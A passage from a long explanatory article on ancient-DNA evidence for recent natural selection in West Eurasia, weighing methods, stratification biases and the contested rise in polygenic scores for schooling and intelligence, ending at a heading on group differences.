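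Biased weights could also have produced the 0.3 itself. Living Europeans' proportions of hunter-gatherer, farmer and herder ancestry vary with geography. If a GWAS fails to separate the effects of northern ancestry from those of a northern environment, it will therefore give the wrong weights to alleles that were typical of one ancient group. Sohail and colleagues found that the hunter-gatherers' height score shifted when they changed the source of the weights, even with the most firmly established alleles, and called this "troubling". According to Gusev, a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues found the same kind of north-south bias in a large GWAS of schooling and also detected it in ancient DNA. *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics*, a review of research on ancient DNA and complex traits, warns that many of the problems with these tests are especially severe for ancient genomes.

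### What a sound test needs

To separate selection from migration, researchers have to account for changes in ancestry over time. Suppose an allele had a frequency of 60% in the farmers and 30% in the hunter-gatherers. In a later population with 80% farmer ancestry, mixture alone would give a frequency of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54%. If the frequency then rises steadily to 58% while ancestry stays the same, migration can't explain the rise, but researchers still have to show that the rise is larger than drift would produce. This procedure accounts for the population's history, but it doesn't test whether the GWAS was right about what the allele does.

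Researchers can check the weights by estimating them in an unrelated population. In a GWAS in Japan, for example, some alleles that don't affect schooling will seem to, because schools and ancestry both vary within Japan. But there is little reason to expect these errors to match the genetic differences between Europe's hunter-gatherers, farmers and herders, so they should mostly cancel out when researchers score ancient Europeans. Markers do lose accuracy over such a genetic distance, which usually makes a real trend harder to detect, so failing to find a trend this way is only weak evidence against one.

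Ideally, researchers also choose the alleles in the unrelated population. Suppose two alleles each add 0.05 cm to height, one more common in northern Europe and the other in the south. In a stratified European GWAS, the northern allele seems to add more than 0.05 cm and passes the threshold for the list, while the southern one seems to add less and misses it. The resulting list contains too many northern alleles, and correcting the weights afterwards doesn't restore the missing southern ones. This could have affected the early family checks on height, because Turchin's team chose its alleles from GIANT before estimating their effects in siblings.

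Sibling comparisons remove stratification more directly. A brother and sister usually grow up in the same region with the same diet, and chance determines which of them inherits a given allele from a parent. In the north-south example, northerners with the allele would be no taller on average than their siblings without it, and the false 0.2 cm would disappear.

Comparing siblings also removes a separate error, which comes from the way parents raise their children. Parents with alleles that favour schooling may read more to all their children, including those who didn't inherit the alleles. A standard GWAS attributes part of that benefit to the children's own alleles, because children who carry them are more likely to have such parents. Siblings share the same parents, so comparing them avoids this error.

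Family-based estimates need far more data than most studies have had. The UK Biobank sibling analysis of height used about 35,000 siblings, while the standard GWAS used 337,000 people, so the sibling weights were much noisier. This noise may explain some of the drop in the height signal with sibling weights. The signal also dropped sharply between the GIANT and standard UK Biobank weights, but noise can't explain that drop because the UK Biobank sample was bigger than GIANT's.

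Better weights may also change conclusions about selection in living people. The studies of family size in Iceland, Britain and the United States used standard weights, and all found that alleles associated with schooling were becoming rarer. Gusev reports that Tan and colleagues, using family-based estimates, found that the genetic correlation with number of children was about zero for schooling, though with wide uncertainty, and positive for cognitive performance. Kong and colleagues measured the Icelandic score across generations and found that it did fall, but it is less certain that the alleles responsible directly affect schooling or intelligence.

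To make a convincing claim about the past, researchers therefore need a trend that remains after they account for ancestry. It must also appear when they calculate the scores with weights from an unrelated population and with weights from families. Akbari and colleagues had about 160 times as many ancient genomes as Woodley's team to search for such a trend. Even if a schooling score showed a sound trend, researchers still would not know what it meant for people's actual abilities.

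## What do 16,000 ancient genomes show?

For a decade, searches of ancient DNA from West Eurasia found few signs of natural selection. In the first genome-wide scan, in 2015, 12 places in the genome passed the usual statistical threshold. In a 2024 scan, 21 did, even though researchers had published thousands of ancient genomes since the first scan. In April 2026, Akbari and colleagues reported 479.

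The researchers had many more skeletons than earlier teams, but Reich gives even more credit to the statistical method Akbari developed, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*.

### The people in the sample

The 15,836 ancient people lived over a span of 18,000 years, and the team produced new data for 10,016 of them. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024), the first posted version of the study, covered 8,433 people. The team revised it before final publication with the help of online comments from Gusev and from Coop, who had helped to expose the false height signal.

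The comparison group consists of 6,438 living people. Most are UK Biobank volunteers born in 58 countries, with at most 300 from each country so that British people don't dominate the modern end of the series.

Most ancient skeletons yield only part of a genome. The team filled the gaps by imputation, which works because people inherit neighbouring alleles together. If nearly everyone today who has alleles A and B also has C next to them, a skeleton with A and B probably had C too. After removing variants prone to errors, the team had 9.7 million left to test.

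### Does a person's date predict their alleles?

Migration is the main obstacle to detecting selection in ancient DNA. When herders from the steppe moved into Europe about 4,500 years ago, they contributed 40% to 80% of the later population's DNA, and almost every allele became much more common or much rarer. Most earlier teams modelled later populations as mixtures of older ones and looked for alleles whose frequencies didn't fit the model. But selection usually changes an allele's frequency less than migration and drift do, so even a large sample helps little with this approach.

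On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reich describes ancient West Eurasia as an "archipelago" of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few centuries between big migrations. Ancestry hardly changes within one of these populations, so migration can't explain a change in allele frequency there. Drift can, but it is as likely to make an allele rarer as more common. The table follows one allele through three such populations, using invented frequencies.

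| Population | Frequency at the start | Frequency 500 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 4,000 years ago | 22% | 24% |
| Hungary, from 3,000 years ago | 35% | 37% |
| Italy, from 2,000 years ago | 41% | 43% |

The small rises within each place are evidence of selection, but the large differences between the three places aren't, because they may come entirely from ancestry. "If all the arrows point in the same direction, we win," Reich says. Drift would produce rises in all three places one time in eight, but 20 rises out of 20 only about once in a million.

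In practice, the team didn't have to divide people into islands. They calculated how genetically similar each person was to every other person and used these similarities to predict how similar their populations' allele frequencies should be. For each allele they then fitted this equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

The left side is the log odds of the allele in the population a person belonged to. On the right, *α* sets the allele's general level, *t* is the date when the person lived, and *s* is the selection coefficient. The last term, *g*, is the part that ancestry and drift can explain. It can vary between people but must be similar for people who are genetically similar.

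Two farmers who lived in the same valley 500 years apart share most of their ancestry, so *g* must be nearly the same for both. If later farmers consistently have the allele more often than earlier ones, the difference must come from *st* rather than *g*. A farmer and a steppe herder share much less ancestry, so *g* can explain a large difference between them. The test is whether the equation fits significantly better when *s* can take any value than when it is zero. The team also estimated separately how much each allele's frequency fluctuates, so that an allele with unusually strong drift wouldn't be mistaken for a selected one.

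Fitting the equation for every person and every variant would have taken about 6,500 years on a single processor. To test single alleles, the team therefore left out close relatives and grouped the remaining people into 2,000 clusters by ancestry and date. Half the clusters contained four people or fewer.

In the equation, the log odds change by *s* every two generations, or 58 years. A published *s* of 1% therefore means an advantage of about 0.5% per copy each generation. The typical selected allele in the study has an *s* of 0.86%, which would raise its frequency from 10% to 33% in ten thousand years.

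The equation assumes that *s* was the same everywhere and at all times. That is unrealistic, as the team acknowledges, and it makes the test likely to miss alleles that selection first favoured and then opposed.

### Where to draw the line

Dividing *s* by its standard error gives a score, *Z*. In theory, a *Z* above 5.45 would be convincing, because chance would produce one that large only about once in 20 million tests. But the actual scores were much too high across the whole genome, with a median *Z* squared 4.75 times what chance should produce.

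The usual remedy is to shrink all the scores until their median matches what chance would produce. This would have raised the cut-off to 5.45 × √4.75, or 11.9. The remedy assumes that selection hasn't affected the typical variant. Akbari and colleagues rejected that assumption because most of the genome seems to lie close enough to a selected allele to be inherited with it to some extent.

The team set the cut-off using GWASs of 452 traits in the UK Biobank. An allele that selection favours must affect the body in some way, so it should turn up in GWASs more often than a random allele, while a false positive should turn up about as often as a random one. When the team raised the cut-off, the proportion of alleles linked to at least one trait rose at first, as false positives dropped out. It levelled off at a *Z* of 8.23, at about 5.2 times the rate for random alleles. This suggests that few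 false positives remained, so the team used 8.23 as the cut-off.

They use the same reasoning to estimate how many weaker signals are real. If half the signals in a group are real, the group's alleles should turn up in GWASs at 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.1 times the random rate.

This calibration would fail if false positives were also unusually common among GWAS alleles. They could be, because GWAS alleles and harmful mutations are both concentrated in functional parts of the genome, and selection against harmful mutations changes the frequencies of nearby variants. When the team adjusted for this, the plateau fell from 5.2 to about 2.4 times the random rate, but it began at the same *Z*. In simulated populations without directional selection, the proportion of GWAS alleles didn't rise.

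The surrounding DNA provided a further check. When an allele spreads quickly, nearby variants become more common too. This effect was stronger around alleles with higher scores, as expected if selection caused the scores, so most of the 479 signals are probably real. The claim that each has a more than 99% probability of being real is less secure, because it depends on the calibration.

### What selection acted on

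Of the 479 places, 69 are in the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes. Earlier scans had reported 38 places outside it, but only 18 passed the new test. Most of the other 20 seem to have been effects of migration that looked like selection.

Some individual alleles became much more or less common. One that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, rose from almost 0% to about 20% in the past 4,000 years. Farmers had been eating wheat for thousands of years by then, so the allele probably spread because of some later change, perhaps a new infection. An allele that makes tuberculosis much more likely in people with two copies rose to about 9% by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to 3%. Another, which promotes baldness in men, fell from about 50% to 20% in 7,000 years. It also straightens hair and may have other effects, so its decline doesn't show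 that balding men had fewer children.

To see which kinds of traits selection had affected most, the team divided the selected variants' share of each trait's heritability by their share of all variants. A ratio of 1 means that the selected variants account for no more of the trait's heritability than their number would predict. The last column compares selection in the Bronze Age with selection in earlier periods. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

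| Traits | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Stronger in the Bronze Age? (*Z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, immunity and inflammation | 5.68 | 3.12 to 8.24 | 3.96 |
| Heart and metabolism | 2.07 | 1.27 to 2.87 | 3.58 |
| Behaviour | 1.23 | 0.99 to 1.46 | 1.96 |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 0.99 | 0.90 to 1.08 | −0.61 |

Selection on immunity and metabolism therefore grew stronger within the period that the genomes cover. This is more direct evidence that human evolution sped up than anything available in 2007, though it doesn't show how fast people evolved before farming. Reich was surprised that the change came so late, because he had expected the first farmers to show the strongest response. He suggests that the Bronze Age, with its dense settlements and close contact with animals, was a greater shock to the body than the start of farming.

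Reich calls it "a wrong conclusion" to infer from the bottom row that selection did not act on mental traits. The ratio depends on variants that each have a strong signal, and mental traits have few of those.

### How weak signals add up

In the earlier example of a trait with 10,000 equal alleles, selection increased the average by one standard deviation in ten thousand years by raising each allele's frequency from 50% to 50.5%. In the team's units, that is an *s* of 0.01% per allele. The typical standard error for a common allele is 0.17%, 17 times as large, so no single-allele test could detect the change.

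But averaging 10,000 independent estimates divides the standard error by 100, the square root of 10,000. The average *s* would still be 0.01%, with a standard error of 0.0017%. That would put it about six standard errors from zero, provided that researchers knew which allele at each site raised the trait.

The team looked for such signals in 563 GWASs of people with European ancestry, using three tests. In the first, they calculated a polygenic score for each person and fitted an equation like the one for single alleles to test whether the score changed with date, after allowing for genetic similarity. The result, *γ*, is the change in the score per ten thousand years, in standard deviations among modern people. The second test uses only the direction of each allele's effect, not its size, because size estimates may not carry over well between populations. The third measures the correlation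 across the genome between an allele's effect on the trait and its selection coefficient.

The team repeated the first two tests 100 times for each trait, randomly assigning the direction of each effect. The resulting scores shouldn't show a trend, so the team used any trend that appeared to correct the real results. The team left the HLA region out of all three tests because a few powerful alleles there could have dominated the result.

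For 44 of the 563 GWASs, all three tests were significant after correction for the number of traits. The table shows some of them, with standard errors.

| Score | Change per 10,000 years (*γ*) | Using direction only | Correlation with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 | +1.20 ± 0.13 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 ± 0.12 | +0.70 ± 0.13 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 | +0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.15 ± 0.03 |
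| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 | −0.79 ± 0.12 | −0.18 ± 0.02 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 | −0.97 ± 0.13 | −0.14 ± 0.02 |
| Darker skin | −1.80 ± 0.10 | −0.75 ± 0.12 | −0.17 ± 0.04 |

The result for skin colour is much smaller when the team ignores effect sizes, because a single gene accounts for about half the shift. The first two columns nearly agree for the three scores linked to cognition, so those signals don't come from just a handful of alleles. The team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before they stopped being significant.

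The correlations in the last column are clear but low. A correlation of 0.13 means that effects on intelligence test scores account for less than 2% of the differences in selection between alleles. So even if the trend is real, most selection in West Eurasia acted on other traits.

### How big was the rise, and when did it happen?

Figures given in interviews tend to be higher than the published ones. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reich said the intelligence score had risen by "about a standard deviation", and Patel concluded that the median had moved to the 85th percentile. The published estimate is 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.98. On that estimate, a person with today's average score would have been at about the 77th percentile ten thousand years ago, among people of the same ancestry. These percentiles are for the genetic score, which predicts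 only part of the differences in people's test results.

The rise wasn't steady either. When the team repeated the analysis in 2,000-year windows, most of the signal in all three scores came from before about 2,000 years ago. After that, *γ* fell towards zero.

Reich says that selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when it reached a "two standard deviation strength". That is a rate per ten thousand years, so the score would have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations in those 2,000 years, which is more than half of its total rise over the ten thousand years.

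Reich had instead expected any selection on such a trait to be strongest in recent centuries. The result makes a large, steady rise in the last 2,000 years unlikely, but a short window gives a less precise estimate than the full series, so a small rise or fall is still possible.

Selection for lighter skin was also strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, according to Reich. An allele that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis spread until about 2,000 years ago and then became rarer. Whatever changed around that time probably affected much more than the alleles linked to test scores.

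The ancient rates are slow by modern standards. The schooling score rose by 0.63 standard deviations per ten thousand years, while in Iceland it fell by 0.1 over the twentieth century. At the ancient rate, reversing that decline would take about 1,600 years.

None of the three results for brain volume was significant. Larger brains and more schooling share some of their genetics, with a genetic correlation of 0.26, so selection on schooling alone should have raised the brain-volume score too, but only by about 0.26 × 0.63 = 0.16 standard deviations. With standard errors like those in the table, a rise that small would usually not be significant, so these results are only weak evidence against selection on schooling.

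The team also tried to find out what explained the schooling result. Another group had split the genetics of schooling into a part shared with cognitive tests and a part covering everything else that keeps people in school. Both parts showed a significant trend, and the difference between them was not significant.

### Migration moved the scores more than selection did

The rise of 0.74 is the change within populations of constant ancestry. The actual average score in Europe changed far more, because people with different scores moved in. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reich put the intelligence score of Europe's hunter-gatherers at three standard deviations below the modern average. The early farmers who followed scored at about the modern average, and the later steppe pastoralists scored lower than the farmers.

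With these figures, if farmers contributed 80% of the ancestry in a region where only hunter-gatherers had lived, the average score there would rise by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations without any selection. That is more than three times the rise Akbari and colleagues attribute to selection over ten thousand years.

This gap doesn't mean that the farmers were cleverer, because drift and slightly biased GWAS weights can both create such gaps between ancient groups, as with height. Reich said of them, "That doesn't prove selection. That's just migration." The method controls for genetic similarity, which excludes such gaps from the analysis without testing whether they are real.

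The most dramatic readings of the study nevertheless rely on this gap. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on the website Anthropology.net, attributes the Aporia article that called hunter-gatherers "much duller" to Emil Kirkegaard, who published it nine days after the 2024 preprint appeared. That claim compares hunter-gatherers with farmers, the comparison that the team's method is designed to exclude.

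Patel asked whether a migration should count as selection if a population spread partly because of its genes, as Hawks argues populations often did. Reich agreed that this "probably should count in some respects". But a migration changes the whole genome at once, so researchers cannot tell from the allele frequencies whether useful genes, better tools or luck caused the migration.

### Is the cognitive signal real?

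Reich says that the team was "incredulous" when the schooling result appeared, and tried to make it go away. They first checked height. Without correction for ancestry, the height score seemed to change over time with a *P* value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, a trend that chance would almost never produce. After the correction, *P* was 0.21, which chance could easily produce. So the method removes the kind of false signal that had misled researchers for years.

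The second check used GWASs from East Asia. For schooling, the team chose and weighted the alleles using East Asian data, then calculated scores for the ancient West Eurasians. The scores still rose, with *P* values between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ for the two score-based tests and 4 × 10⁻¹² for the correlation. Schooling was the only one of 31 traits that passed the corrected threshold on all three tests.

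The result from East Asian GWASs is the paper's strongest evidence that the cognitive signal isn't an artefact of stratification, because biases in those studies are unlikely to match ancient European ancestry.

The East Asian check can't separate the effects of children's own alleles from the effects of how their parents raised them. Only family-based GWASs can, and they are still small. The ones the team used had a median sample size of about 13,000 people.

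With family-based effects, the schooling score again rose, but the evidence was weak, with *P* values of 0.027, 0.016 and 0.029 on the three tests. Together these are little stronger as evidence than a single result, because the tests use the same genomes and GWAS and tend to agree. Correcting for 34 traits would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0015, and all three *P* values are more than ten times that. But schooling was the only one of the 34 traits to reach the uncorrected 0.05 threshold on all three tests, and the team already had strong reasons to expect a signal there.

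The team also tested alleles that parents carry but didn't pass on to their children, which can affect the children's schooling only through the home or through relatives. Two of the three tests found no clear signal (*P* = 0.92 and 0.95), while the third gave *P* = 0.009. These mixed results don't settle how much of the trend comes from the direct effects of people's own alleles.

The schooling score therefore meets two of the requirements for a convincing trend well, since it rose after correction for ancestry and with weights from an unrelated population. Its support from family data is only suggestive. The intelligence score has less support of its own. The team did its most detailed checks on schooling, which has the largest GWASs, and those checks support the intelligence result mainly because the two scores overlap heavily.

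### What other scans found

Barton, who also worked on the West Eurasian study, led a similar one in East Eurasia. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues tested about seven million variants in 1,862 ancient people, 867 of them with new data, and found 40 signals of selection. As in the west, selection acted especially strongly on immunity and metabolism. Allele frequencies and scores for complex traits tended to move in the same direction in both regions. The main exception was skin colour, because most of the lightening in East Asia happened more than ten thousand years ago.

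Barton and colleagues suggest that both regions responded to the same change, from foraging to producing food. If the cognitive scores also rose in the east, that would count against explanations specific to Europe. But the paper's abstract describes the agreement on complex traits only in general terms and doesn't mention cognition or schooling. The two studies also come from the same laboratory and use the same statistical method, so any flaw in the method could affect both.

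Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) ran a more independent test in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, using a different method on 7,244 ancient and living people from five regions. They predicted each variant's frequency in every population from that population's mixture of ancestries, then looked for variants that didn't fit the prediction. They found 24 signals of selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas, and none in South Asia or Africa, where they had the least data or the least statistical power.

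Twenty-four is far fewer than 479. Colbran and colleagues compared several European scans and concluded that they rank the selected places in a similar order and differ mainly in their thresholds for counting a place as selected. Their own study used the standard correction, which shrinks the results until the median variant looks like chance. Their method would also detect an allele with an advantage of 2% per generation only about half the time, even in Europe, so it was unlikely to find most of the weaker alleles on the list of 479.

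They agree that many more alleles were probably under weak selection, but consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify them. The disagreement is about whether selection has affected the typical variant. If it hasn't, Akbari and colleagues set their cut-off too low and some of the 479 signals are false. If it has, the standard correction discards real signals. The GWAS plateau and the traces in the surrounding DNA suggest that it has, but the plateau comes from an unusual method that other teams have not yet tested on their own data.

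This dispute matters less for the cognitive scores than it might seem, because the scores depend on thousands of alleles that neither team could detect individually, and the polygenic tests are calibrated separately.

Colbran and colleagues also tested complex traits. They guarded strictly against stratification by leaving Europe out of the main test when they used a GWAS of Europeans, and East Asia when they used a GWAS of East Asians. Like the second of Akbari's three tests, theirs uses only the direction of each allele's effect. But they tested body measurements, blood traits and diseases, not intelligence or schooling, so their study provides no evidence for or against the cognitive trend.

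Akbari and colleagues found that the score for waist-to-hip ratio fell by 0.76 standard deviations per ten thousand years, but a result from Colbran and colleagues raises a question about this decline. They found that the alleles affecting the ratio in women differ less in frequency between populations than expected from drift, as if selection had kept the trait stable. They found the same when they included Europe. They also found signs of stability for type 2 diabetes, for which Akbari and colleagues had found a decline that just missed the corrected significance threshold.

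Both results could be true. Colbran and colleagues compared populations using only the alleles most firmly linked to each trait, while Akbari and colleagues followed changes over time and included thousands of weaker alleles. Their test could therefore have detected a slow drop that the other missed. But the alleles that lower the risk of diabetes are largely the ones that raise the schooling score, so if selection held the metabolic traits steady, the rise in the schooling score is harder to explain.

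## Does a higher score mean people became more intelligent?

When the Broad Institute announced the 2026 study, it warned that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier". Other writers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same work. In Aporia, Kirkegaard found "strong evidence of natural selection for higher intelligence/education" in the study's first posted version. *Communism and Cold Winters Theory*, also in Aporia, treats trends in genetic scores as trends in "mean IQ". Quillette's *Selective Pressure, Selective Silence* (2026) takes the study to mean that psychological and cognitive traits "vary by population history".

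The Institute's main argument is that household income and years of schooling meant nothing in the Stone Age, so the alleles now linked to them must have spread for some other reason. This argument is conclusive for schooling but weaker for intelligence. People in 6000 BC remembered, planned and reasoned, and some surely did so better than others. Akbari and colleagues correctly call the traits "unmeasurable in preliterate societies", but a trait can exist without anyone measuring it. The warning that the study didn't show a rise in intelligence is therefore right, but intelligence may still have risen.

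Kirkegaard also responds to Coop, who criticised the first version of the study. The family-based tests were too small to give convincing *P* values, so Kirkegaard looked at the direction of the estimates instead. All six, three for schooling and three for cognitive function, pointed upwards. This is a fair point and adds a little to the evidence that the alleles became more common, but it doesn't show how they affected the people who carried them.

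### How much does a score predict?

Geneticists judge a score by how much of the variance in a trait it explains. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, an essay on Gusev's blog, The Infinitesimal, collects the figures from studies up to 2024. A score based on about 450,000 UK Biobank volunteers explained 2.88% of the variance in results on a short intelligence test, among people whose data had not been used to build it. Rare mutations in genes linked to cognition explained another 0.17%. A score built to predict schooling explained more, about 6% of the variance in cognitive performance, because its GWAS had about three million participants.

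A score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.22 with IQ. If you pick two people at random, the one with the higher score will also have the higher IQ about 57% of the time. The essay puts the limit for any score based on common alleles at about 19% of the variance. A difference of one standard deviation in such a score would correspond to 6.5 IQ points, which is less than the typical difference of 8 points between two tests that the same person takes a month apart.

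These figures are strong evidence against the IQ predictions that companies sell to individuals, which the essay criticizes. They matter less for ancient DNA, because averaging over thousands of people cancels out most of the noise in individual predictions. A score that predicts poorly for individuals can still show a real change in a population, if it predicts poorly because of random noise and not because it measures something other than intelligence.

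Some of it is something else. The sibling study that had corrected the height results also estimated how much of each trait a GWAS of unlimited size could explain, with and without the effects that disappear when researchers compare siblings:

| Trait | All GWAS associations | Direct effects of people's own alleles |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 13% | 4% |
| Intelligence tests | 24% | 14% |

The genetic signal for schooling shrinks by more than two-thirds, and the signal for intelligence shrinks by about two-fifths. By this measure the intelligence score is sounder than the schooling score, although the 2026 team did its most detailed checks on schooling.

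In another study, a schooling score explained 12% of the variance in schooling, but only 5% after researchers adjusted for the parents' schooling. This drop exaggerates how much the score reflects family background, because the parents' schooling partly reflects alleles that they passed on. According to The Infinitesimal, a 2024 study found that alleles in uncles, aunts and other relatives could account for the whole drop, so it need not come from parenting. Wealth or social position that lasts for generations would produce this pattern.

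### From 0.74 to IQ points

The intelligence score rose by 0.74 standard deviations in ten thousand years. Two simple ways of converting this rise into IQ points give results that differ by a factor of ten.

Suppose that the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, and that the heritability of IQ is 50%. The direct method multiplies the rise by the correlation between score and IQ, which is the square root of 0.05, or 0.22:

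0.74 × 0.22 = 0.165 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points

This counts only the change that the score predicts. It assumes that changes in all the other alleles that affect intelligence had no net effect.

The other method assumes that selection acted on intelligence itself, and that the score is a noisy sample of the alleles involved. Selection on a trait moves all its alleles, including those that GWASs have missed or measured badly. An allele that contributes more to the variance also contributes more to the rise, in the same proportion. The score captures 5 of the 50 percentage points of variance that genes explain, or one-tenth, so the whole rise should be ten times as large:

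0.165 × 10 = 1.65 standard deviations, or about 25 IQ points

The results depend heavily on the inputs, so the table repeats both calculations with other values. The 19% heritability is the essay's limit for common alleles.

| Variance explained by the score | Heritability | Direct method | If selection acted on intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 points | 25 points |
| 2.9% | 50% | 1.9 points | 33 points |
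| 10% | 50% | 3.5 points | 18 points |
| 5% | 19% | 2.5 points | 9 points |

The 0.74 is uncertain, with a range of about 0.50 to 0.98. Across that range, the first row runs from 1.7 to 3.3 points by the direct method and from 17 to 33 points by the other.

These numbers are estimates, since nobody tested the ancient people and the percentages all come from living people. Both methods assume that the alleles cause the differences in test results associated with them, and that the alleles had the same effects thousands of years ago. Even if both assumptions hold, the methods only estimate how people with ancient and modern allele frequencies would differ if they all grew up in today's conditions.

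Each method also has a weakness. If selection did act on intelligence, it probably also affected alleles that GWASs have not measured well, so 2.5 points would be too low. But the 25-point estimate multiplies every error by ten. If stratification or family background produced only a fifth of the 0.74, 5 of the 25 points would be error.

Better scores could help to decide whether selection raised the frequency of all the alleles for intelligence or only of those that the old score captured. If it raised them all, a score that explains 20% of the variance instead of 5% should show a rise about twice as large, close to 1.5 standard deviations. If the alleles that the old score missed did not change in frequency, the rise should shrink by half, to about 0.4.

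### What else could selection have favoured?

If selection acted on some other trait, the intelligence scores could have risen even if being more intelligent gave people no advantage. Metabolism is the obvious candidate. The score for body fat fell by more than the intelligence score rose, and Akbari and colleagues found that the alleles behind the two trends overlap heavily.

They connect the fall in body fat to the thrifty-gene hypothesis. Hunter-gatherers who stored fat easily could survive the days between successful hunts. Once people had stores of grain, the same alleles brought less benefit and more harm. One objection is that early European farmers often went hungry, as their skeletons show. Reich answered on the Dwarkesh Podcast that fat helps someone through two bad weeks but is long gone by the time a famine arrives three or five years later.

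Selection against body fat might have raised the intelligence score as a side effect. The body-fat score fell by 1.04 standard deviations. If both scores are about equally accurate, explaining the full 0.74 rise in the intelligence score this way would require a genetic correlation of about −0.7 between body fat and intelligence. If the correlation were half as strong, selection against body fat could account for half of the rise.

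If an allele makes people leaner and also slightly better at reasoning, selection for leanness will make the population better at reasoning, even if reasoning itself isn't selected for. Pleiotropy therefore matters more for explaining why ability rose than for deciding whether it rose. But if the score includes alleles that don't affect reasoning at all, as a schooling score certainly does, it could rise without people becoming better at reasoning.

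An allele that delays parenthood will show up in a GWAS of schooling even if it has no effect on thinking, because people who become parents at 18 often leave school early. Reich said on the podcast that the schooling signal disappears if researchers control for women's age at first birth, so selection may really have acted on the timing of births, as the Icelandic data also suggested. But the signal would also disappear if schooling influenced the timing of births. People who stay in education tend to postpone having children, so controlling for age at first birth removes much of schooling's own effect on family size.

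This explanation requires later parenthood to have once been an advantage, though it was a disadvantage in twentieth-century Iceland. That is possible where many children die. Suppose couples who started early had six children and half survived, while couples who waited until they had more land or animals had five and 65% survived. The late starters would average 3.25 surviving children and the early starters 3.

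Reich also suggested that selection acted on something broader, such as planning or the ability to defer gratification. The alleles that predict more schooling today also predict a leaner body, a faster walking pace and a higher income. A tendency to give up something now for a later benefit might contribute to all of these. It would also have mattered to farmers, who had to save seed grain through a hungry winter. Reich called this explanation hand-waving, and it is still speculative.

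He was less convincing when he argued that ancient societies did not value intelligence much. He said that the Bible and Homer praise strength, courage, religiosity and beauty, but Homer's Odysseus is famous for his cunning, and the Book of Proverbs repeatedly recommends wisdom. Selection also depends on who leaves surviving children, and a trait may have helped people do that even if poets did not praise it.

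Hawks offers a more social explanation. He thinks the people of ten thousand years ago whose genes are most overrepresented today were those who made large groups work despite the drawbacks, put up with barely edible new foods and looked after difficult animals. Any alleles slightly correlated with those choices would have spread. Some may have affected intelligence, but others could have affected patience, sociability or tolerance for boredom.

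### Tests or temperament?

A 2021 study subtracted the genetic associations with cognitive performance from those with schooling, and treated the remainder as the non-cognitive part. According to Aporia, people with higher non-cognitive scores tend to be more conscientious, agreeable, open, outgoing and emotionally stable, but also have a higher risk of several mental illnesses.

The data were too noisy for the 2026 team to tell which of the two parts had risen more. The parts may still have risen by different amounts.

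The score for household income rose by 1.12 standard deviations, clearly more than the intelligence score. If selection had acted on intelligence and raised the other scores only as a side effect, we would expect the intelligence score to have risen most, unless the income score is more accurate. But the scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell, which fits badly with selection for the non-cognitive part alone, because that should have raised the risk of mental illness. Perhaps selection favoured a mixture of traits, or different traits in different millennia.

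The candidates are also limited to traits that modern researchers have measured. The Broad Institute points out that an allele may have effects that are undiscovered or missing from the databases. For example, a GWAS cannot detect resistance to a disease that died out in the Iron Age.

### Would the alleles have had the same effects in a Bronze Age village?

An allele's effect on a trait depends on how people live. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (2021) that culture can mask, unmask or reverse a genetic effect. GWAS results therefore describe a particular society at a particular time. This limit is easy to overlook because most participants come from Western, educated, industrialised and rich countries.

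For example, an allele for short sight makes little difference to someone with glasses, but it could have left a hunter unable to hunt. An allele that makes reading difficult has no effect on reading where there is no writing. An allele that increases appetite might help a child's brain develop in a village that is often short of food, but lead to obesity and diabetes in a rich country.

The alleles in a schooling score could work in similar ways. Some may help children sit still and listen to an adult for six hours a day. That leads to better marks and more years of education, but it might have been useless, or a drawback, for a boy herding goats. Others probably affect memory or the speed of thought, which would be useful almost anywhere. It would therefore be surprising if none of the effects carried over to earlier ways of life, but no one knows what proportion did.

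Scores also rely on markers, and Hawks points out that the links between these markers and the causal alleles may have been different in ancient populations.

Researchers can't give a Bronze Age farmer a test, so the nearest substitute is to see how well the scores work in living people with other backgrounds. A 2022 study built scores from white British volunteers in the UK Biobank and applied them to other volunteers in the same project. The Infinitesimal gives the percentage of variance that the scores explained in each group:

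| Origin of the people tested | Intelligence test | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Poland | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| China | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Nigeria | 0.6% | about 0% |

The intelligence score lost as much of its accuracy in Poles as it did in Nigerians. Scores usually become less accurate as genetic distance increases, but that can't explain the loss in Poles, who are genetically close to the British. The cause may be that the score partly reflects British social conditions, such as regional or class differences, that Poles did not grow up with. Language may have contributed too, since many of the Polish, Chinese and Nigerian volunteers probably took a verbal test in their second language.

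If the intelligence score predicted intelligence as weakly in ancient West Eurasians as it did in these Polish volunteers, the direct method would convert the rise of 0.74 into less than one IQ point.

### What follows for group differences?

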